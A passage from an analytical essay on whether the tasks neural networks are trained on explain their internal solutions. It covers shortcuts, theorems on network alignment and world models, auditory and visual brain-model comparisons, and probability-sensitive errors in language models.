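Cao and Yamins do not claim that any task has a unique solution. They note that large networks have room for more solutions, so the principle should work best for networks that are only just big enough for the task. They also accept that a brain structure may be a historical accident, in which case there is no reason to expect a trained network to share it.

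### Hard in the right way

By this definition, naming objects both in ordinary photographs and in copies with misleading textures is harder than naming them in ordinary photographs alone. Anything that solves the first task also solves the second, but the reverse is false, because the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs did badly on photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Training on ImageNet never required the harder task.

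ImageNet is hard in other ways, but these don't necessarily prevent shortcuts. Adding 1,000 categories would make the task harder by Cao and Yamins's definition, but it would not penalise a network for using texture unless texture failed to predict the category in some of the new photographs. A harder task rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut fails often enough to affect training.

An analyst arguing from a task's difficulty therefore has to know which shortcuts are available and check that the task penalises each of them. Step 1 of the five-step argument already required this work. The analyst could avoid it by counting a task as hard only when networks learn the intended solution, but then the claim that hard tasks force the intended solution would be true by definition and would predict nothing.

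### Theorems about similar networks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the informal principle into theorems about pairs of networks. Each unit in a layer applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, to the weighted sum of its inputs. For an input x, let z_A(x) and z_B(x) be the lists of these sums in one layer of network A and one layer of network B.

The layers are weakly aligned if

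z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + a

for every input x in the task's data, where T is a fixed matrix that preserves all the information in z_A and a is a fixed list of numbers. Neuroscientists use a similar comparison when they predict a neuron's response from a weighted sum of a network's units. Strong alignment is stricter, because each unit in A must have its own partner in B whose sums are the same up to a scaling factor.

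Weak alignment does not usually imply strong alignment. Suppose A has two units with sums u and v, while B has two units with sums u + v and u − v. Either pair can be calculated from the other, so the layers are weakly aligned, but no unit in A matches a unit in B. ReLU puts a bend in each unit's output where its sum crosses zero. A's bends are at u = 0 and v = 0, and B's are at u = −v and u = v. The next layer can only take weighted sums of these outputs, which does not move the bends, so it cannot be weakly aligned across the two networks if it uses these units.

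Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem runs this reasoning backwards. If two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, their bends must be in the same places, so the units that matter must match one to one. A unit matters, or is "used", if its bend falls within the range of the task's data and affects the next layer. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given design could solve the task to a required accuracy, and let d be the number of units in A's layer. Then

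share of A's units with a partner in B ≥ m/d.

If the layer has 1,000 units, the theorem guarantees partners for at least 80 per cent of them when the task needs at least 800, but for only 5 per cent when 50 would be enough.

The number m measures difficulty more precisely than Cao and Yamins's definition does, but researchers still have to estimate it for real tasks. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the additional units are useful. They propose testing this by removing units or narrowing layers.

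The second group of theorems explains why networks might be weakly aligned in the first place. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer and are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units. Then the layer before it is strongly aligned, and the same argument applies to the layer before that, and so on towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. Two different hidden layers can sometimes produce the same result, but these exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights. However, training does not sample that space evenly, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it tends to reach the exceptions.

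Real networks match only approximately, so a further theorem allows for error. Let e be the mismatch at the last layer, let θ be how closely two units must match to count as partners (1 is perfect), and let L₁ to L_k limit how much the mismatch can grow at each of the k steps back. Then

share of matched units ≥ 1 − e²(L₁L₂…L_k)² / ((1 − θ)²d).

If a layer has 1,000 units, θ is 0.9 and every L is 2, then e must be no more than about 0.03 to guarantee that 90 per cent of units match five layers back, and no more than about a millionth to guarantee it twenty layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these limits for standard networks, so it is unclear how much the theorem guarantees for deep ones.

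Some experiments support the general picture. Yamins and Nayebi describe networks similar to AlexNet, trained to classify ImageNet from different random starting weights. At each layer, the networks were close to weak alignment before the nonlinear function, moved apart after it, and came together again at the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi also cite work on recurrent networks, in which harder tasks led to more similar dynamics even though the weights became more different.

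### Two networks with the same shortcut

All these results concern how similar two networks are, and two networks might be similar because both use the same shortcut. In the original cue-conflict test, AlexNet classified images by texture more often than by shape. Networks of that type could therefore agree closely because they all favor texture.

In some cases, the theorems give a reason to expect networks to agree on a shortcut. On the coloured digits, where colour predicts the label better than shape does, the most accurate rule follows colour whenever the two conflict. If two minimal networks learn that rule and their outputs match, zippering implies that their hidden layers will usually match too. Requiring higher accuracy on the same data would make the intended solution less likely, because a network that ignored colour would score too low.

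Another problem is that the definition of alignment compares networks only on the task's own data. Suppose two networks are trained on the images in which stars and moons always appear in their own corners. One has a unit that outputs 1 for the shape of a star and −1 for the shape of a moon, and the other has a unit that outputs 1 for the stars' corners and −1 for the moons' corners. The two units give the same value for every training image, so they count as perfectly matched, even though one detects shape and the other location.

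The assumption of minimality adds to the difficulty. If a network had both a shape unit and a location unit, they would duplicate each other on the training images, so the network would not be minimal. A minimal network that uses location therefore has no shape unit to fall back on if location stops being predictive. Real networks often have redundant units, which may make them more robust than the theorem's ideal networks and the theorem less applicable to them.

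### Agents that adapt to every change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent performs well under many distributions and ask what its behaviour must then contain. The agent observes part of its environment, makes one decision and receives a score, called its utility. The environment's causal model consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

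A local intervention changes one variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on the other variables, such as setting it to a particular value or adding a constant. The agent's regret δ is the average utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. Richens and Everitt prove that if regret is at most δ under every local intervention and every random mixture of them, the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect its utility. The model's error is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. The approximate model may omit some weak causal links.

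The theorem also requires that the decision not change the environment in a way that affects the utility, a condition that holds for classifying a photograph but not for driving a car. The best policy must differ between at least some distributions, which excludes tasks where the agent can always copy the right answer from its input. The theorem holds only for "almost all" environments, because in a few finely balanced ones a variable can change without affecting the average utility of any decision.

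The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that after one intervention "yes" is better than "no" by an amount a, and after another "no" is better by an amount b. If the first intervention happens with probability p and the second otherwise, an optimal agent switches from "no" to "yes" at

p = b/(a + b).

A switch at 0.25 means a is three times b. Richens and Everitt show that enough such switching points determine both the graph and its probabilities.

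A network that recognises cows by grass has high regret after an intervention that replaces grass with sand, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem is therefore consistent with what is known about shortcuts, but it is little help to an analyst who knows only that a network scores well on the training distribution. In the five-step argument, good performance in new conditions follows from the claim that the network uses the intended regularity. Richens and Everitt instead have to assume good performance in a vast range of new conditions before they can conclude anything about what the agent has learned.

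The result is more useful as a limit on what training can achieve. Suppose a learner sees only how often a disease and a cloudy X-ray occur together. If the disease causes the cloudiness, an X-ray that a technician has deliberately made cloudy gives no information about the disease. If the cloudiness somehow caused the disease, that X-ray would be as informative as any other cloudy X-ray. The best answer after the intervention depends on the direction of causation, but both directions can fit the same training data. More examples from the same distribution would not settle the question, although data from other distributions or extra assumptions might.

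Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes must still learn some causal facts, but not the complete causal model. To apply this to a real network, an analyst would need to know which changes the network can handle and which causal facts it must learn to handle them.

### Agents that can reach many goals

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), varies the goals of an agent that acts repeatedly in one environment, instead of changing the environment. A world model here is an estimate of the transition probabilities, where each is the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Some goals consist of several sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth.

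The environment must have a finite number of states and at least two actions, its probabilities must stay the same over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the complete state and always choose the same action in the same circumstances. If, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, then an observer can work out an estimate P̂ from its choices alone, with

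|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

for any n above 1.

The observer gets this information by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, before trying an action 100 times, the agent could choose between the goal of getting a particular result at most k times and the goal of getting it more than k times. If its preference changes when k is around 30, the probability of that result is about 30 per cent.

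For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P = 0.001, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without distinguishing some rare transitions from impossible ones.

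The theorem depends on the goals requiring many steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals concerning only the immediate result of its first action while its choices contain no information about the transition probabilities. An image classifier gives a single answer to each image and has no long sequences of sub-goals to reach, so the theorem gives no reason to think it has learned a world model.

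The theorem's condition on performance may be stricter than necessary. In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. An observer could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

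But an accurate world model in this sense doesn't have to contain the regularity the analyst had in mind. It has to predict what happens next, and a rule that extends a planet's elliptical orbit can do that without Newton's law. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also doesn't cover changes in the environment's probabilities. Adapting to such a change requires more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment.

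*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends this line of work to agents that see only part of their environment, sometimes choose at random, and perform well on average rather than on every goal. One of its theorems measures how much success an agent loses when it cannot tell two situations apart. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening after one history and a 10 per cent chance after another, and the agent's memory is the same for both. Any fixed bet on the event is right for one history and wrong for the other. The wrong bet wins 10 per cent of the time where the best bet would win 90 per cent, so the agent loses 89 per cent of the achievable success for that history, and 44 per cent on average over the two.

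The overall loss depends on how often the evaluation includes such pairs. If they make up 1 per cent of the cases, an agent that confuses them loses only 0.44 per cent of the achievable success. Similarly, a classifier that fails on cows on beaches loses little if beaches are rare in its test. Nayebi also proves that two agents with almost no regret and no unnecessary distinctions in memory must make the same distinctions, up to a change of labels. These are the distinctions that the tests reward, and Nayebi says that no such theorem can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

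### Hearing in natural and unnatural environments

None of these theorems shows how much a particular real-world task constrains its solutions. Francl and McDermott (2020), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, investigated this for hearing by changing the environment in which networks learned. People judge where a sound comes from partly by comparing when it reaches each ear and how loud it is there. The ears, head and torso also filter sound differently depending on its direction, which helps people judge how high the source is. In ordinary rooms, echoes arrive from misleading directions and background noise hides part of the sound.

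Francl and McDermott trained ten networks to report the direction of a sound from the signals that a mannequin's ears would receive in simulated rooms, with natural sounds, echoes and noise. On new simulated sounds, their average error was 4.4 degrees horizontally and 5.3 degrees vertically, not counting front-back confusions. The networks also did about as well as people on recordings from a real conference room, except that they confused front and back, as people do when they cannot move their heads.

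The networks behaved like people in more specific ways too, although nobody had trained them on human judgements. They relied mostly on differences in arrival time for low-pitched sounds and on differences in loudness for high-pitched ones. When Francl and McDermott replaced the mannequin's ears with simulations of other people's ears, the networks' judgements of height generally collapsed, while their horizontal judgements hardly changed. The same happens to people who wear moulds that alter the shape of their ears.

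The networks also reproduced the precedence effect. If two clicks come from different places a very short time apart, people hear one click at the position of the first. Researchers have often explained this as an adaptation to echoes, which always arrive after the direct sound.

When Francl and McDermott trained networks in unnatural environments, without echoes, without noise or without natural sounds, the networks' behaviour differed from people's. According to the McGovern Institute's *Where did that sound come from* (2022), how they failed depended on the environment they had learned in. This is better evidence for constraint-based explanation than a match between networks and people alone, because the experimenters changed the proposed cause and the human-like behaviour changed with it.

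The experiment also shows why naming a task is not enough to explain a network. All these networks learned to locate sounds, but those trained in an echo-free world did not need to cope with echoes. They could succeed in ways that would fail in an ordinary room, just as networks trained on ImageNet could succeed by using texture.

The information available to a network can also matter. Nerve cells in the ear fire in precise time with incoming sound waves. *Models optimized for real-world tasks* (Saddler and McDermott, 2024) tested how precise this timing must be to reproduce human hearing. Models with precise timing located sounds and perceived speech more like humans do, although the need for precision depended on the task.

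### More accurate vision models and the brain

Recent findings about vision are harder to reconcile with the contravariance principle. Yamins and Nayebi treat the fact that more accurate networks predict neurons better as one of the main facts their theory should explain. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 135 networks with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys, and found that recent networks had become worse at predicting the neurons as their accuracy on ImageNet improved. Three other sets of IT recordings showed the same trade-off.

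*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that, on one widely used benchmark, networks predicted IT better as their accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70 per cent. The best of these explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above 70 per cent, the fit declined as accuracy rose. EVA-02, a 2023 network that classified images more accurately than people, predicted IT only as well as a small network from 2019.

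Scoring 85 per cent on ImageNet is a harder task than scoring 70 per cent by Cao and Yamins's definition, because every network that does the first also does the second. The harder task has fewer solutions, but they are less like the brain. This does not refute the tautology. One possible reply is that the brain doesn't solve the harder task, so there is no reason to expect networks that do to converge on it. That reply works for networks that outperform people, but only four of the networks that Linsley and colleagues tested did so, while 111 were about as accurate as people.

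The later gains in accuracy more plausibly came from cues that primate vision makes little use of. The 2023 recordings mapped which parts of each image excited the neurons. IT neurons responded to faces, other objects and surroundings associated with faces, whereas the best-matching units of highly accurate networks responded strongly to the background. Each monkey saw only 14 images, and the neurons came from areas known to respond to faces, so these maps are weak evidence about IT as a whole. But the 2025 paper also compares networks with people, who marked the parts of many ImageNet photographs that they found useful for recognition. Agreement with these human maps likewise fell among the most accurate networks, some of which relied on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

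To test whether the networks' design was the cause, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to classify ImageNet images while also matching the human maps. These networks predicted IT neurons better than any of the others, and the additional training did not reduce their accuracy. Networks of similar accuracy can therefore rely on different features, so high accuracy on ImageNet does not force a network to use the features that people use.

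Greater scale can also make networks more like brains. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) trained networks to recognise everyday sounds in scenes with several sources, and those trained on larger datasets better matched both human behaviour and brain responses. One possible reason for the difference from vision is that scenes with overlapping sounds are closer to what human hearing deals with. However, the comparison involves different senses, datasets and measurements, so it cannot isolate the cause.

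A network that fits neurons well can also differ from human vision in ways that ordinary photographs don't reveal. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. For example, an image might produce the same activity in one layer of a network as a photograph of a dog, even though people see no dog in it. Such an image would show that the network ignores something human vision depends on. Linsley and colleagues list metamers and visual illusions among the aspects of human perception that are still hard to reproduce with task-trained networks without special measures.

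## What the ideal solution explains when the network does not implement it

Someone analysing object recognition would not have predicted that the most accurate image networks would use backgrounds and watermarks. A defender of task analysis might answer that the analyst described the wrong task, and that the real training objective would explain the network. A more modest defender would keep the ideal solution as a standard and study how the network departs from it. Sceptics think both defences are too easy, because for almost any behaviour an analyst can find some task for which it is ideal.

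### Analysing the real training objective

People use language models to decode ciphers, sort lists and do arithmetic, but most of the models' training consists only of predicting the next word, or part of a word, in text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should start from that objective and treat a model as a next-word predictor even when someone is using it for arithmetic.

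Their argument uses Bayes' rule. To find the most probable output for an input is to find the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor, the likelihood, measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second, the prior, measures how common the output is as a piece of text. In the cipher rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, a coded message has only one correct decoding. Every other decoding has a likelihood of zero, so the prior should make no difference. But a trained network estimates the likelihood imperfectly and gives wrong decodings a likelihood above zero, so the prior can affect which decoding it produces.

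One of the test messages decodes to "Well, if they don't code, so be it", where "come" would be a far more usual word. Suppose a model's estimate of the likelihood favours "code" by 20 to 1, but the prior favours "come" by 100 to 1. The model's combined odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of "come". If more practice with the cipher raised the likelihood ratio to 1,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of "code".

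McCoy and colleagues therefore expected models to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text. They also expected better results on tasks that are common on the internet, because models get more practice at them. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4, a leading model in 2023. The counting figures are from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

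| Task | Probable answer or common task | Improbable answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Jumbled words: 13% |
| Reverse the order of words | Ordinary sentence: 97% | Jumbled words: 53% |
| Count letters | 30 letters: 97% | 29 letters: 17% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Multiply and add | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | A similar formula with no common use: 0% |

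Sorting numbers provides a control for sorting words. In a large sample of internet text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as its reverse, but descending numerical order appeared only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. If frequency is what matters, GPT-4 should find alphabetical order much easier than its reverse, but neither numerical order much easier than the other. It sorted 82 per cent of number lists correctly in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, so its trouble with reverse alphabetical order was not a general difficulty with sorting backwards.

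The analysis also predicts specific mistakes. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 encoded sentences in which they had replaced one word with an improbable word of similar spelling. GPT-4 wrote the usual word more often than the actual one. For example, it decoded "otters" as "others" in a sentence about collaboration. With ciphers it had barely learned, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" soliloquy. A system with almost no information about the likelihood would do the same, because it would rely on the prior.

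One result does not fit. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift cipher in the sample of internet text, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one letter (82 per cent) and three letters (76 per cent). McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from the sample. That may be right, but people outside OpenAI cannot check it, and the same explanation could be given for any other mismatch.

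In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), the later journal version, McCoy and colleagues state that the prior matters in these tasks only because the model's likelihood estimates are noisy. A perfect learner would decode the improbable sentences too. The ideal solution to the real training task therefore explains the direction of the model's errors, but not why it makes any. Explaining that requires knowing something about what training fails to learn.

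### What later models do

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the GPT-4 tests on o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy on rot-13 still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. The differences between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, though some came back when the tasks got harder. For example, when all the words on a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

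Some of the remaining difference appeared in the length of o1's reasoning. When o1 made acronyms, it got 100 per cent right using the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent right using the second letter, which is a much rarer task. But it produced far more hidden reasoning text for the rarer task, a difference in difficulty that accuracy alone would have missed.

Counting has changed more. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items and measured how far each could go before it was wrong more often than right. The median limit was 50. Claude Fable 5 counted correctly up to 317, apart from a few isolated errors. Models are almost always right until they approach their limit, so those with limits well above 30 no longer show the contrast between 29 and 30.

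Beyond the limit, many wrong answers are round numbers. McCoy and colleagues' analysis would predict this for a model that has lost count, since round numbers are common in text. But Dai and Fan did not compare the answers with how often each number occurs in text, and some errors follow a different pattern. In one test of Gemini 3.7 Flash, 32 of the 47 errors past its limit were exactly 100 too low. Frequency seems unlikely to explain an answer of 337 for 437 items, since neither number is round.

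The choice of separator also matters. One model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. The separator would make no difference to an ideal counter. Perhaps commas are easier because they are more familiar, but the experiment doesn't show this.

### Explanations that cannot fail

The most serious objection to redescribing the task is that an analyst can do so after every failed explanation. Suppose an analyst says that a network recognises objects by their shape, but the network turns out to use texture. The analyst can then say that the real task was ImageNet, where texture is good enough. If the network relies on texture even more than the best rule for ImageNet would, the real task becomes ImageNet with this loss, this network and this much training. The task then includes everything that produced the network,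 and calling the network a good solution to it rules nothing out.

McCoy and colleagues regard o1's improvement as consistent with their approach because OpenAI trained the model to reason. They regard its remaining sensitivity to probability as consistent too, because the model had probably also learned to predict text. They would also have had an explanation if the sensitivity had vanished or stayed as strong as before, so the mixed result is weak evidence for the approach as a whole.

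The o1 result is better evidence for the narrower claim that models do better when the correct output is probable. McCoy and colleagues published that claim in 2023, before o1 came out, and o1 could have contradicted it by doing equally well on probable and improbable sentences. A new description of the task avoids the objection if someone uses it and the training data to derive a prediction before observing the behaviour, and the prediction could turn out wrong.

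The 2023 version of the study covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the journal version, McCoy and colleagues ran more tests of this kind on Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. More probable outputs led to significantly better accuracy in all but two of the comparisons. The exceptions were Gemini, which could not decode any of the messages, and Claude 3, which was about equally good at forming common and rare words from initials. Llama 3 was also an exception in counting, because its accuracy did not follow a number's frequency more closely than the number's size.

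These successes are not very impressive, because anyone who had seen GPT-4's results could have guessed that similar models would behave similarly, without any theory of next-word prediction. Predicting results on a new kind of task would be more impressive. McCoy and colleagues expected the probability of the *input* to matter less than that of the output, because networks often generalise to unfamiliar inputs. The exception should be tasks where the answer cannot be worked out from the input.

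The researchers found that input probability had little or no effect on most tasks, then looked for a task where they expected a large one. They chose recalling the birthdays of public figures, which a model without a search engine can know only from its training. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 23 per cent for the people mentioned least often online to 99 per cent for those mentioned most often. This confirmed the prediction, but few people would have expected otherwise. Their correct prediction of a general asymmetry between inputs and outputs is more useful because it is much less obvious.

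These predictions are all about which of two cases will be harder, not by how much, and nobody derived the figures of 51 and 13 per cent from the objective. McCoy and colleagues also accept that other ways of modelling text would probably produce the same sensitivity to probable outputs. Their results support an explanation based on the statistics of text more than one based specifically on next-word prediction.

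### Learning from departures

An ideal solution can be informative even if a network does not follow it. Ku and colleagues recommend comparing language models with ideal reasoners and using the differences to find behaviour that needs an explanation at Marr's lower levels, in the network's methods or its hardware. For example, the laws of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

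When researchers asked GPT-4 for all four probabilities and combined its answers, the results differed systematically from zero, much as people's do. Each estimate might look reasonable by itself, so the error is apparent only when the combined answers are compared with the ideal. That comparison doesn't explain why the error occurs.

The comparison is most exact when researchers can calculate the ideal from the training data. Izzo (2026) does this in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. A token is a word or part of a word. For any passage that occurs in the training text, the training loss is lowest if the model predicts

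P(next token | passage) = (times the token follows the passage) / (times the passage occurs).

If a phrase occurs 200 times in the training text and "house" follows it 50 times, the ideal prediction for "house" is 25 per cent. Izzo compared these ideal predictions with those of Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. The sample was balanced between short and long passages and between common and rare ones. The models' predictions matched the ideal almost perfectly for about a fifth of the sample. Larger models generally came closer, but predictions still differed greatly from the ideal on a long tail of passages.

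Izzo then tested possible causes of the difference, including chance, since training starts from random weights and presents the text in a random order. But separately trained copies of each larger model differed less from each other than from the ideal, so most of the gap in those models must be systematic.

The final layer of the network also restricts its predictions, because it cannot produce every combination of them. This restriction was not the main reason the models fell short of the ideal, at least for the roughly 84,000 passages in the sample. Izzo calculated how closely predictions could match the ideal if this were the only restriction, and they matched it far better than those of any real model.

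Pythia is trained on text in blocks of 2,048 tokens, and each prediction uses all the earlier tokens in the block. Strictly speaking, then, the loss depends only on passages that begin where a block begins. Surprisingly, in a third comparison the models' predictions were closer to the ideal calculated from the whole training text than to the ideal calculated from those passages alone. This is partly because the whole text contains about 2,000 times as many examples, which makes the frequencies more reliable. But the models also treated a passage in nearly the same way wherever it began in a block. The objective did not directly encourage this, so an analysis of the objective alone would have missed it.

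Izzo's ideal takes the training objective literally. Most long passages occur only once in the training text, so the ideal is to repeat whatever followed them, with complete certainty. For a sentence that is not in the training text, the formula gives no prediction. McCoy and colleagues can make predictions about new sentences only because they treat the objective as predicting internet text in general and assume that networks will generalise from the examples they have seen. That assumption is reasonable, but it is about networks as well as their task.

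### Poorer versions of the ideal

Marr faced a similar problem in explaining how people judge shape from shading, because they seem to use a poorer method than the best available. In the imaginary conversation that closes his book, a critic asks whether it is a waste of effort to develop a superior theory that neurons cannot easily carry out. Marr replies that the full theory, a set of equations by Berthold Horn, is probably indispensable background for discovering the "poor man's version" that people use. He suspected that this version depends on simplistic assumptions that are often false. Someone who knows the full theory can see what those assumptions leave out, and can test whether people misjudge shape when the assumptions are false.

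This is a good reply when the poorer method uses the same information as the ideal one, only more crudely. But many shortcuts use different information. For example, a network can detect pneumonia by recognising the hospital from metal markers beside the patient, and studying diseased lungs would not lead anyone to those markers.

The training-ideal rule is a better benchmark in such cases, because it includes any shortcut that improves performance on the training distribution. Hermann and colleagues used it as a benchmark to measure shortcut bias. A hospital deciding whether to trust the network should still compare the network with the intended solution, since the training-ideal rule may be just as unsafe as the network.

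Resource-rational analysis tries to explain the departures themselves. It looks for the method with the highest value of

expected benefit − cost of computation,

so that a rough method can be the best one for a system with little time or memory. This may turn an apparent mistake into a sensible economy. But it also gives the analyst another number to adjust, because almost any crude method is best if thinking costs enough. The explanation is convincing only if there is independent evidence of the cost.

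### Fitting an ideal to any behaviour

The philosopher Patricia Kitcher criticised Marr's theory in 1988 for relying on assumptions of optimality. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had made a similar criticism of biologists who explained every feature of an animal as an ideal adaptation. Evolution can only modify existing bodies, and some features are by-products of others, so there is no general reason to expect the best possible eye or method of seeing.

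Gilman (1996) replies in *Optimization and simplicity* that Marr's theory is not purely optimising, and that the confusion arises partly because Marr did not always follow his own official method. Marr's account of how the retina detects edges supports this reply. He proposed that the retina blurs the image slightly and then looks for places where the second derivative of brightness crosses zero, because brightness changes most steeply there. Rumana points out in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* that Marr chose these operations partly because they require little computation. They can miss rounded edges and respond to glare, so they are not an ideal way to find the edges of objects.

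Rumana identifies a different weakness in the example. Marr decided that the retina's task was edge detection partly because its cells respond to edges. He then used his solution to that task to propose a circuit for the cells, without direct evidence that they were connected that way. If an analyst infers the task and the mechanism from each other, it is no surprise that they fit. Rumana recommends studying cases where researchers can describe the task and the mechanism independently, such as how barn owls locate sounds.

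Trained networks should be among the best of these cases, because engineers write down the loss and choose the data before the network exists, whereas evolutionary biologists have to infer what natural selection favoured. But much of this advantage disappears when a company keeps its training data secret, or trains a model for several purposes in turn, as with GPT-4 and o1.

In *A Critique of Pure Vision*, Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski doubt that Marr had the right task. They describe his approach as close to the view that vision builds a detailed model of the scene, largely without help from the other senses or from plans for movement. They think that vision evolved to guide action and represents only what is useful at the moment. If so, even a perfect solution to Marr's problem might address a problem that the brain does not have.

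Churchland and colleagues draw some of their evidence from illusions of movement. Two dots at opposite corners of an invisible square alternate with two dots at the other corners, so that they appear to move either sideways or up and down. When many such squares appear together, people see all of them move the same way. If people saw each square's direction independently, with both directions equally likely, ten squares would all match only about once in 500 times. Shimon Ullman had written an algorithm that matches moving dots using only local information. Churchland and colleagues accept that it shows one way to solve the problem, but the illusion suggests that the brain solves it differently.

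Sound can also change what people see. A dot that blinks on and off beside a square seems to stay in place. If a tone plays in the left ear when the dot appears and in the right ear when it disappears, people see the dot move behind the square. This is good evidence that vision uses hearing, but it doesn't show that task analysis is mistaken. An analyst could add sound to the information available and work out the ideal solution again, though this would be useful only if the new solution also predicted new illusions.

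In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a broader complaint, calling Bayesian models of the mind "just-so stories". They argued that modellers can choose the prior, the likelihood and how heavily to penalise different errors so freely that they can fit almost any result. Suppose a person sees a line 10 centimetres long and judges it to be 8. A Bayesian estimate averages what the person sees and what they expected, weighting each by its reliability. An expectation of 6 centimetres that is as reliable as the person's sight gives 8, and so does an expectation of zero that is a quarter as reliable as their sight. If the person had answered 7, other choices would have fitted just as well.

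Thomas Griffiths, who later co-wrote *Embers of Autoregression* and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, replied with three colleagues. They argued that Bayesian modelling is a framework that experiments test through particular models, and that most researchers who use it do not claim that people are optimal. Bowers and Davis answered that many of these researchers do seem to claim this, and questioned how much the models are worth if the researchers don't.

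The reply is right about particular models, but only when something other than the behaviour fixes the prior. For example, researchers could measure the lengths of lines that people usually meet before asking anyone to judge one. McCoy and colleagues did something similar when they counted words and tasks in internet text, although they had to assume that this text resembled GPT-4's training data. Izzo did not need that assumption, because Pythia's training text is public. Counting fixed the ideal predictions in advance, so Pythia's predictions could fail to match them, and for many passages they did.

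## How far behaviour under new conditions can be predicted

The ideal predictions for Pythia came from counting passages in its training text. The last step of the five-step argument is about new conditions, where there is nothing to count yet. An analyst can base a forecast on the intended solution, on the training-ideal rule, or on measurements of which features the network uses.

### Three forecasts for two networks

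These forecasts can be far apart, as the earlier example with two noisy features shows. The core feature is right 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, and their errors are independent. Suppose networks A and B both add up the two features, but A gives the shortcut 0.6 times the weight of the core feature, while B gives them equal weight. In the new conditions, the shortcut reverses.

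| Rule | Familiar data | Shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Intended solution | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Training-ideal rule | 95.0% | 63.5% |
| Network A | 94.9% | 71.4% |
| Network B | 94.9% | 56.9% |

An analyst forecasting from the intended solution needs to know only the task and whether the core feature will stay reliable. The forecast here is 90 per cent, much too high for both networks. An analyst using the training-ideal rule must also know how both features relate to the label in the old and new conditions. That forecast, 63.5 per cent, is closer, but too low for network A and too high for network B. The training-ideal rule also gives no single forecast when several rules tie for best on the training data.

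Only the measured weights give the right forecast for each network. Even with them, the analyst must know which features to measure and how those features will relate to the label in the new conditions. Real networks are also more complex than these two, so a feature's influence on familiar inputs may differ from its influence on unfamiliar ones.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) produced a similar result with a trained classifier. Shape predicted the label about 85 per cent of the time, while colour matched it in 98 per cent of the training examples and 2 per cent of the test examples. The classifier's accuracy fell from nearly 99 per cent to 14 per cent on the test examples. Classifying by shape, the intended solution, would have scored about 85 per cent on the test, and classifying by colour alone about 2 per cent.

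### Copies with the same score

Networks A and B are equally accurate on familiar data, so their accuracy there cannot show which will do better after the reversal. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on familiar data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently under new conditions.

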